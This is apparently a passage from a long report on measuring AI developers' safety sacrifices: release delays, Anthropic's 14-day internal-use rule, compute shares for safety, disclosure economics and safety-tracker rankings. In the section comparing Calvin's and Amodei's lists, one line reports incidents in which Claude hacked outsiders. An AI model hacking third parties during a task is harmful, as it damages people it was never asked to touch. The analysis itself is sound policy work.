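Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and chips on post-training, as it would have done anyway. The release of Fable 5.2 in November is consistent with a normal gap between runs, since new models often need follow-up work, but also with a real delay. Another commenter replied that Amodei had discussed the delay so publicly that someone inside would expose it if it were fake. A third thought Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice people's trust for so small a gain.

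Those replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they do little to rule out the more ordinary possibility that the run would have slipped to December anyway, because a chip delivery was late or an experiment failed, and that Anthropic then found a good use for the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats his earlier point that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions.

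Even a real six-week postponement may slow progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he works with. He estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland notes that Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime. The postponed run can presumably use what the researchers learn before it starts.

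The amount of time a developer gives up can be quite different from the amount of lead it gives up, because its rivals may slow down too. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount during the autumn. If so, both developers lost roughly six weeks, and Anthropic gave up little of its lead over OpenAI, though it would still have lost some of its lead over Chinese developers. The delay could still be worthwhile, since a cautious person may want both developers to move more slowly.

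#### The 14-day rule

In the same essay, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Mynavi News, staff may still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

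Anthropic loses part of its internal lead under the rule because staff have to keep working with older models for two weeks, but the rule doesn't delay any release. With the invented model from an earlier section, which made research 25% faster, a 14-day wait would lose three and a half days' worth of work at the old pace. If a model doubled the pace of research, the loss would be 14 days' worth.

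Anthropic would face this delay again with each new frontier model, so the effect could add up. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though he is very uncertain about these figures. Still, his estimates imply that the less-publicized rule could matter several times more than the delay that made headlines, provided Anthropic keeps to it.

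Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether it does. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety research, and a project on making models follow instructions better could count as safety or capabilities research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions evaluators who could judge that distinction, but contains no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Such a log would be fairly easy to keep, and outside organisations with employee-like access, which Johnson lists as METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could compare it with the date training ended.

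### Why the share price doesn't settle it

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches takes this to mean that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost.

The day was a bad one for such a test. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy the stock, and Tech Trenches concedes that it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic had also been trading for only eleven days, so nobody knew how much its price normally moved. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so investors could have taken it into account before buying any shares.

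Investors had more than the delay to react to in the essay. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible and that Claude had sped up the work. According to Mynavi News, this passage drew attention and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. An investor who concluded that Claude could replace those companies' products had a reason to invest in Anthropic unrelated to the delay.

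A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so even a cleaner price movement wouldn't measure a lab's lead. A delay could raise expected profits by making a disaster or a harsh new law less likely, even while a rival catches up. Share prices also can't be used to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because OpenAI's shares aren't listed.

Sales figures would be more informative. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. A late model therefore probably costs the company money. But postponing a training run would lose revenue only from the date the model would have gone on sale, and by then many other things will have changed.

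### Ways to approximate the counterfactual

A plan that a developer wrote down before the safety concern arose is the best substitute for knowing what it would have done otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra's October release and Anthropic's November training run are both plans of this kind, but the public learned of each plan only when it learned that the plan had changed. A developer could fix this by giving a sealed schedule to an auditor or an embedded evaluator, who would open it after the developer announced a delay. Plans for big technical projects still tend to be optimistic. If a developer's training runs usually start two weeks late, a six-week delay for safety is closer to four. A developer that knows people will judge it by its schedule can also put an early date in the plan and get credit for a safety delay when it misses that date.

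Without a plan, we can compare the gap between training and release with the developer's earlier gaps. But this comparison misses any caution that has become routine, and it can make the extra work that a larger model needs look like restraint.

Rivals' gaps over the same months also help estimate how much of the growth in a developer's gap comes from causes that affect the entire industry, such as a shortage of chips or larger models. Suppose the developer's gap grows from two months to four, while its rivals' gaps grow by half a month. Subtracting that half month from the developer's two-month increase leaves 1.5 months to explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the safety concern, the developer's gap would have grown by as much as its rivals' did.

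That assumption is doubtful here. A few companies build frontier models, and in 2026 safety problems slowed more than one of them. If the rivals' extra half month was itself a safety delay, we shouldn't have subtracted it, and the developer's delay was two months. A chip shortage that affected only this developer would cause the opposite error, because it would leave the rivals' gaps unchanged and be wrongly counted in the 1.5 months. Imprecise dates add further error. If each of the four gaps in the calculation could be off by a week in either direction, the remainder could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 months.

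We can't properly do this calculation for Mythos. The interval from 24 February to 9 June was 105 days, but nobody has published the date Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 finished training. Developers would lose very little by publishing those dates, even a year late, and doing so would make claims like Amodei's much easier to check.

Forecasts are another possible baseline. If forecasters in March gave a median release date of mid-April for some model, and the developer then announced a safety delay and released it in June, the two months between are a rough estimate of the delay. The forecasters have no stake in making the developer look careful, and their date already allows for ordinary slippage. But they have to know the model exists, and in February the public didn't know about Mythos. They may also expect a cautious developer to be slow, in which case their forecast already includes the delay they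 expect from its caution, and the method doesn't count it.

The remaining source of evidence is employees who were there, who can know whether the servers were ready, whether the safety team asked for more time, and whether anybody argued for releasing the model sooner. Amodei is one such witness, as are the OpenAI researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1. But most witnesses have an interest in the answer. Staff who own shares may want their employer to look responsible, while those who left in anger may want it to look careless. Memories also change, and people who lived through a long delay may sincerely remember the most admirable reason for it.

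Testimony is more convincing when it comes from several people separately or goes against the speaker's interest. A sales manager's complaint that the safety team cost the company a quarter's revenue is better evidence of a safety delay than a chief executive's proud announcement of one. Employees' silence may mean that there is nothing to expose, but it is weaker evidence than the commenter under StanislavKrym's post supposed. Only a few people may know the training schedule, and someone who noticed that a run was going to be late anyway might not think that worth losing a job over.

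## Computing power, staff and money given to safety

A developer also uses up part of its lead when it moves chips or researchers from capability research to safety, because its next model then arrives later or is less capable. Nobody announces this slowdown as a delay, and the safety delay D doesn't include it. To estimate it, an outsider has to know how the developer divides its resources and then convert that division into time.

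### From computing power to months

The crudest way to convert computing power given to safety into a delay is to assume that a lab's progress is proportional to the computing power it uses for capability research. A lab that moves 10% of that power to safety then progresses at 90% of its former pace, so what would have been twelve months of progress takes 12 / 0.9 = 13.3 months, a delay of about 1.3 months.

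The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because research has diminishing returns. A lab that loses a tenth of its chips will drop the experiments it expects to be least useful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, again assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, losing 10% of its computing power slows the lab by about 5%, so a year's progress takes 12.6 months. If the lab's stock of chips is growing, the delay is shorter still, because the lab does each postponed piece of work with more chips than it would have had on the original date.

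The table gives the delay to a year's progress, in months. The last column applies Gan's formula and his assumption that the stock of chips doubles every six months.

| Research computing moved to safety | Proportional | Square root, fixed stock | Square root, growing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the invented developer with a 121-day lead had moved 10% to safety for a year, it would have used between 14 and 41 days, or 12% to 34%, of that lead. The range is wide because the square root is an assumption that outsiders can't confirm or rule out with the data they have.

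The table also applies only if the chips came from capability research, but a lab can take them from customers instead. Gan's model starts with 50% of computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If the lab cuts the customers' share to about 35% and moves the difference to safety, its safety computing nearly triples. The lab loses sales but keeps its full lead, because every new capability still arrives on its original date. Lost sales might leave a real company with less money for chips, which the model ignores. So when a lab announces that it has doubled its safety computing, outsiders also need to know what it cut.

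They also need to know what the lab would have spent on safety anyway, a baseline like ordinary preparation time. A lab that gives safety 10% of its research computing, but would have given it 6% regardless, has raised that share by only four percentage points.

Researchers' time is harder to convert into delay. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an Anthropic estimate, which implies that staff would have to work about 40 times faster to double overall progress, and guesses that five times faster would be enough. If the same relationship held for small losses, a lab that lost a tenth of its researchers' time would slow down by about 4% on Redwood's guess and 2% on Anthropic's estimate. A year's progress would then take roughly two weeks or one week longer, respectively. This extrapolation is doubtful because both figures describe very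 large gains in speed, and losing some people isn't the same as everybody working more slowly.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise has been tested more clearly than any other public promise of computing power for safety.

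OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. That month, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received this computing power and got far less, out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately respond to its request for comment. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share at 1–2%.

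These reports are good evidence that the team got very little. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI never defined it. One of Fortune's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise could also have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown that OpenAI had missed the target until 2027, three years after the team was dissolved.

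The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounds, because they fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power had doubled every year after that, the same amount would have been 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, it would have given up less of its lead each year.

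### Anthropic's 6%

The closest thing to a successor is Anthropic's estimate, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that safety took about 6% of its research computing. The paper proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three measures for the public to follow, and Anthropic wants outside evaluators embedded in the company to monitor them. Publishing an estimate doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep the share at any level. But Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, so readers could at least see if the share fell.

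So far, the figures cover only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. If the whole 6% would otherwise have gone to capability research, spending it on safety delays capability progress by 0.3 to 0.8 months a year, according to the table.

News reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Soni reports that it was safety's share of research carried out by AI, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), 12% of research computing went to AI-driven research of every kind, in which case the number doesn't measure safety's share. Two independent reporters support the first reading, which is probably right, but the 6% is safer to use.

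Anthropic does not seem to keep routine accounts of this split, so an auditor would have to build them first. Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic's October prospectus describes its computing power as a single pool that the company assesses without separating individual workloads.

Other commitments offer less to check. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a legal minimum, though no developer currently has to follow it. In Gan's account of its example, at least 70% of a developer's computing power would go to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

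### Where the 73% comes from

Gan's allocation model shows what a proper calculation needs. To work out how long a safety programme delays new capabilities, he needs the share of computing power used for capability research, how much the pace of research depends on that share, how fast the stock of chips grows, and the length of the period. To work out whether the delay makes anyone safer, he also needs the productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured that, so he fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgments about the risk of catastrophe. He also assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power. Under these assumptions, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth.

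Anthropic's prospectus provides real data for one of these inputs. Gan concludes from it that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers.

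The 73% also includes free use of Claude, use by Anthropic's own staff, and safety work, so the share that went to capability research was smaller. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million. Subtracting the full $640 million leaves $5.93 billion, or 66%. If 6% of the remainder was safety work, as in the July week, capability research and internal use together come to about 62%.

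These corrections could change the model's recommendation. In Gan's calibration, once capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, extra computing power for safety should come from research, however much customers could use. The estimates of 73% and 66% are above this threshold, but 62% is just below it. Since the customers' 27% is an upper limit, the true research share could be higher than any of these estimates, and Gan acknowledges that it could also be below the threshold.

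If the July week was typical of the months before it, six per cent of the $5.93 billion, or about $360 million, went to computing power for safety in that half-year. Anthropic's revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion.

Outsiders had a fair idea of the split before the prospectus came out. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports of Anthropic's finances, that about 60% of the company's 2025 computing spending went to research and development. The prospectus implies at least 62% for that year, on the broader definition that includes free users. Gan also cites Epoch's estimates that OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. A lab's research share falls whenever its customers' use grows faster than its research does, so this drop is not evidence of restraint.

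### Counting people and papers

In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. How much of this was a sacrifice for safety is hard to judge. Customers pay for reliability and privacy, so a company with no concern for catastrophic risk might have made the same move after a bad summer. The engineers also came from product work, so moving them was more likely to delay new features than the next model. Estimating how much lead time the move used up would require knowing how many engineers stayed on product work, how long the others were away, and whether product work was holding up the next release.

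Departures are easier to verify, since people usually announce them. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman, in an August report on the company's loss of safety researchers. They left around the time Sutskever and Leike resigned or in the months after. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which fits the accounts of the missing computing power. But a list of departures doesn't show how much the safety staff shrank overall, because OpenAI may have hired replacements or moved other staff to safety, and those changes are rarely reported.

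Companies can be compared by their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (8 January 2026) tests a ranking that its author thought was common among people who work on AI safety, with Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it, and the Chinese developers last. The study collects the title and date of each company's research outputs and uses a Gemini model to estimate the probability that each title is about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds the safety probability to yes or no and fits a curve over time for each company. An output therefore counts as safety research if the Gemini model classifies it that way from the title alone.

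The rounding exaggerates small differences between borderline papers, since one with a 51% chance of being about safety counts in full and one with a 49% chance doesn't count at all. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also cautions against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's list is an index of papers, while the other two lists are made up of posts on the company's front page. It says DeepMind's figure is the better guide to how a company's researchers spend their time.

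A larger problem is that companies choose what to publish. A lab has commercial reasons to keep its best capability research secret and reputational reasons to publish its safety research. Suppose a lab finishes 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects in a year, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 15 of the safety projects. Safety makes up 60% of its publications but only 17% of its projects. Grades based on developers' published safety research are subject to the same bias.

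### Who decides what counts as safety

All of these counts depend on how safety research is separated from capability research, and a lot of work is both. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, as it did with GPT-4. Reporters also described Anthropic's estimate differently. Soni wrote that the computing power went to "safety work", while Ghaffary called it "safety monitoring", which sounds like watching models in use and would leave out most research.

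A lab might spend 6% of its research computing power on work that only improves safety, 14% on work that serves safety and capability equally, and 80% on capability. Its safety share is 6% if the mixed work counts as capability, 13% if the lab splits it evenly, and 20% if it all counts as safety. According to Soni, Anthropic counted mixed work as capability, which is why it called its own 6% figure conservative.

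The first rule is the best one for measuring how much of its lead a lab spent. A lab that wanted only a better product would have done most of the mixed work anyway, so that work delayed it little or not at all. The rule is too strict for measuring how much safety research a lab does, since a model that follows instructions is safer whatever the motive for training it.

Work that is plainly about safety can also speed up capability research. In some of his scenarios, Gan assumes that a chip used for safety contributes a fifth as much to capability as a chip used for capability research. Under that assumption, moving 10% of the lab's research computing to safety, as in the earlier example, would delay its capability research by about 11 days a year instead of about 14.

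The effect matters more to a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance. Under one set of Gan's assumptions, a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed regulator would. Finding out whether safety work speeds up capability would eliminate that gap, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

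Because the developer decides which work counts as safety, the lab in the example could raise its reported safety share from 6% to 20% by relabelling the mixed work, without reassigning any chips or researchers. If it published the mixed work as a separate category, outsiders could choose how to count it for their own questions and could easily spot a sudden shift between categories.

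## What developers disclose and what trackers record

Developers chose to publish how long METR worked on o3, when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, and that 6% of research computing went to safety. They can also keep such facts private. Selective disclosure, which means publishing only the facts that favour the publisher, can mislead people even if everything published is true. Outsiders therefore have to decide what to infer from a missing number. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with ordinary companies in mind.

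### How to read silence

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both consider a seller who knows a product's quality. The seller can prove that quality at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie, and buyers know this. Buyers therefore treat silence as a sign of low quality, so sellers disclose.

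To see why, suppose that outside tests of AI models last from 0 to 30 days, with every length equally likely, and that the public prefers longer tests. If no developer disclosed its test length, people would assume an average of 15 days, so any developer that allowed more than 15 would gain by disclosing. People would then know that the remaining developers allowed no more than 15 days and would assume an average of 7.5, so those that allowed more than 7.5 would disclose too. The assumed average would keep halving, a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer that allowed no testing had nothing to gain by disclosing.

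Many AI developers publish no testing times, so some of the assumptions must be wrong. If they all held for AI developers, we could treat every unpublished testing time as roughly zero.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know the company has the information. A silent developer might then have no figure to give, and developers with short tests can hide among those with none. Let p be the probability that a developer has a figure. Developers stay silent if their figure is below some threshold x, and x has to equal the average that people assume for the silent ones, because a developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way. In the 0-to-30-day example, this gives

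(1 − p)(15 − x) = p x² / 60.

If the probability p that a developer has a figure is 50%, the test length x below which it stays silent is about 12.4 days. Published tests would then average 21 days, compared with 15 for all tests, and about three in ten silent developers would be hiding a short test. If p is 90%, x is still 7.2 days, so a developer whose test lasted less than a week can stay silent even when people are fairly sure it has a figure.

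A developer almost certainly knows when a tester's access to a model began and ended, so Dye's argument is a poor excuse for withholding testing times. It is a much better excuse for not disclosing safety delays, since even the developer's own staff may not know when they would otherwise have released the model. Silence about testing times is therefore a worse sign than silence about a delay. However, a developer can avoid learning how long it waited by never writing down a planned release date, and can then honestly say it doesn't know.

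Disclosure may also hurt the developer, as Robert Verrecchia assumed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If publishing a testing time hurts a developer as much as losing credit for five days, a developer with x days of testing ends up with the equivalent of x − 5 days of credit if it publishes. At the threshold, this equals the x / 2 days of credit it would get by staying silent, so x is 10, and every developer with less than 10 days stays silent.

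Developers can probably publish testing times with little commercial risk. Publishing a planned release date is riskier, because rivals can time their own launches around it and customers may put off buying the current model. But once a model is a year old, its originally planned release date is of little use to a competitor, so the developer has a weaker excuse for withholding it.

All four economists also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. That is roughly true of testing but not of delays, since a long delay may reassure people who worry about AI and alarm investors. A developer could keep quiet about a delay because it was embarrassingly long.

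In November 2026, OpenAI tried to start something like an unravelling. It published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed them as a way to monitor the pace of progress. A rival with good figures would have some reason to follow, but it might refuse because the figures could reveal how efficient its training methods are. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer refused for that reason or to hide bad news.

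### Averages with missing figures

The most cautious way to handle missing figures is to assume nothing about them except the lowest and highest values they could have. Say that four of ten models have published testing times that average 15 days, and that each of the other six could have had anything from 0 to 30 days. If all six had none, the average for the ten models is

(4 × 15 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 6 days.

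If all six had 30 days, it is

(4 × 15 + 6 × 30) / 10 = 24 days.

The true average must lie between 6 and 24. More generally, if a share q of the figures is public and averages R, and the missing figures lie between A and B, the true average is between qR + (1 − q)A and qR + (1 − q)B. The econometrician Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind.

The range is (1 − q)(B − A) wide, or 18 days here. Looking at more models doesn't narrow it if the same 60% of developers stay silent. The range also depends on the chosen limits. If a test could last 60 days, the upper bound rises from 24 days to 42. For a safety delay, the time between training and release can serve as the upper limit.

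In all the economic models, developers that don't publish have shorter tests on average than those that do. If that holds here, the true average is at most 15 days, which narrows the range to between 6 and 15 days.

This can change whether tests appear to be getting shorter. Suppose developers disclosed test lengths for eight of ten models in one year, averaging 20 days, and for four of ten in the next, averaging 12. If no test lasted more than 30 days, the true average was between 16 and 22 days in the first year and between 4.8 and 22.8 in the second. These ranges overlap, so tests may have become longer. But if silent developers tested for no longer on average than the others, the ranges are 16 to 20 and 4.8 to 12, and tests did become shorter. Anyone who compares only the published averages makes an unstated assumption about the silent developers.

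The same method works for yes-or-no questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sent a survey to the nine AI companies it graded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). One question was whether the company had released the version of its latest flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes. Google DeepMind answered no, explaining that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and hadn't mentioned them in the model card. The survey table prints the same explanation about Gemini under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake. The other four companies didn't return the survey.

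Three of the four usable answers (75%) are yes, but five of the nine answers are missing, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 89%.

### Two lists about one company

When people argue from lists of examples, nobody can see what they left out, whereas a missing number leaves a visible gap. In October 2026, Amodei made his claim about Mythos in an argument of this kind with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin reports that Calvin was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to criticism of its leaked draft AI bill.

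Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of nine things that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reputation for caution. Four were about speed: an in-house chip team, about $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two were about weaker promises: version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework that, according to Calvin, has no binding rules on internal deployment. The other three were a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

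Amodei's own list also had nine items. Besides holding back Mythos, they were

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law
- strict filters against biological misuse
- calling for the government to have the power to block model releases
- the public conflict with the US defence department in February
- support for controls on chip exports to China
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
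- detailed public reports on risks
- a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

He also answered Calvin's list. He said the four items about speed were ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier AI development, defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

Amodei wrote that his list far outweighed Calvin's. Each man picked examples because they supported his side, so the lengths of the lists don't show what proportion of Anthropic's decisions favoured safety. If a company made 200 important decisions in a year, 180 favouring speed and 20 favouring safety, a critic and a chief executive could each list nine that supported their side. They could do the same if the numbers were reversed.

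The individual items are still useful evidence. Amodei's admission that Anthropic had mishandled some things is credible because it went against his interest. His claim about the biological filters can be partly checked, because he says competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. But of the eighteen items on the two lists, only Mythos is a delayed release. Anthropic lost customers because of the filters and a contract because of its conflict with the defence department, but neither gave a rival time to catch up with its models. Calvin's items about speed show that Anthropic was trying to move fast, which a company can do while holding back a finished model.

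A fair list needs a rule set before anyone knows the results. It could include every model that raises its developer's own best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027. For each one, the developer would record when training ended, when it planned to release the model, when outsiders tested it and which version they tested, every change to the plan with the reason given at the time, and the actual release date. The list would include models that nobody delayed, as well as cases in which safety staff asked for more time and didn't get it. For 2026, this rule would put later Anthropic models like Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 next to Mythos. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason, so that readers can notice when results never appear.

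### The trackers

Several organisations already collect information about AI developers using fixed criteria. They ask the same questions about every company, which avoids the worst problem with Calvin's and Amodei's lists. The table gives the main results.

| Tracker | Latest update | Top result | Bottom result | Still maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) | Yes, twice a year |
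| SaferAI's ratings | July 2026 | Anthropic, 35% (July 2025 scores) | xAI, 18% (July 2025 scores) | Yes |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025 | Anthropic | DeepSeek among the lowest | No updates by July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Yes, but irregularly |
| White House commitments study | 2025 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple | No, a single study |
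| Epoch AI's model database | Continuous | No ranking | No ranking | Yes |

The AI Safety Index is the broadest tracker. Its fourth edition (July 2026) covers 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute gathers the evidence, and seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an A+ is 4.3.

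None of the 37 indicators measures the length of a test or a delay. The closest one assesses whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before release. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and the Anthropic model it examined in most detail was Opus 4.7. So the year's best-known safety delay fell almost entirely within the period the index covers, but no indicator was designed to measure it.

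The survey asks whether outside testers finished before or after broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams in the company. One company answered "after". That company appears to be OpenAI, because the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of after it. The answer helps in judging the internal lead, since a company that gives a model to its own staff before testing is complete isn't giving up any research time for the test.

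A company can also lose marks for not replying to the index's survey, because returning it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. This is much like the penalty for silence in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh, although other things may explain the fall. Mistral, which didn't reply either, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection may be self-serving, but a company could stay silent for this reason rather than to hide bad news.

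Disclosure alone can change a company's rank. Mistral got a D- (0.7 points) for information sharing, and Anthropic got a B+ (3.3 points). If Mistral matched Anthropic's grade and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by 2.6 / 6, or 0.43 points, to 0.76, moving it from last place to seventh, ahead of xAI and DeepSeek.

One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, where Calvin works. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and they graded the companies four months before Calvin's argument with Amodei. If all seven had graded every area, one expert who marked Anthropic a full grade lower throughout would have reduced its score by 0.14, less than its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. Not every expert graded every area, so the effect could be larger.

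SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. A company can therefore score well by writing a good plan for when it would delay a model, even if it has never delayed one.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, did most of the work on AI Lab Watch. He scored companies on what they did to avert catastrophic risks, using weights he chose himself. It had the strictest standards of the trackers, and even Anthropic scored badly in absolute terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover any of the delays or pauses of 2026.

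Three of these trackers put Anthropic first, but their rankings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another, though its own experts assign the grades. An error in the shared evidence could affect more than one ranking.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators of whether a company discloses something. In general, it doesn't matter whether the thing disclosed is good, which is why IBM can come first. In the first edition, for example, a company got a point for revealing how long a model took to build, whether the answer was three weeks or nine months. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the latest edition, so outsiders have less information than they did, although the indicators and the group of companies also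 changed.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including one to test models internally and externally before release. The average score was just over 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study used only public information, so those 11 companies may still have had security measures. Describing defences in detail can help attackers, so Verrecchia's disclosure costs are high here, and a company's silence is weak evidence of poor security.

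METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 published policies but doesn't rank the companies. Nine policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do both. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced about two months later. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, so a reader who relied on METR's comparison today would overestimate what they still promise.

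Epoch AI's model database is the only one of these trackers that consists mainly of facts about models. It lists the developers and release dates of thousands of models and, where known, the computing power and time used to train them, but it doesn't grade the developers. Training details are often missing or estimated for the newest models from the largest developers, and the length of a training run doesn't show when it ended unless the start date is also known.

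### What nobody records

To calculate the share of a lead that a developer spent, an outsider needs five pieces of information about each model. The table shows which trackers record them.

| Information needed | Trackers that record it | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | None | Epoch's figures for how long some training runs took |
| Planned release date | None | Announcements and news reports after a plan changes |
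| Dates of safety testing | None for all companies | Chen's list of published testing times; the AI Safety Index survey on testing and internal use |
| Reason for any delay | None | Policies that set out when a company would stop, compared by METR and rated by SaferAI |
| Date of a rival's match | None directly | Epoch's capability scores and release dates |

Only the last gap is easy to fill from public data, as in the earlier comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

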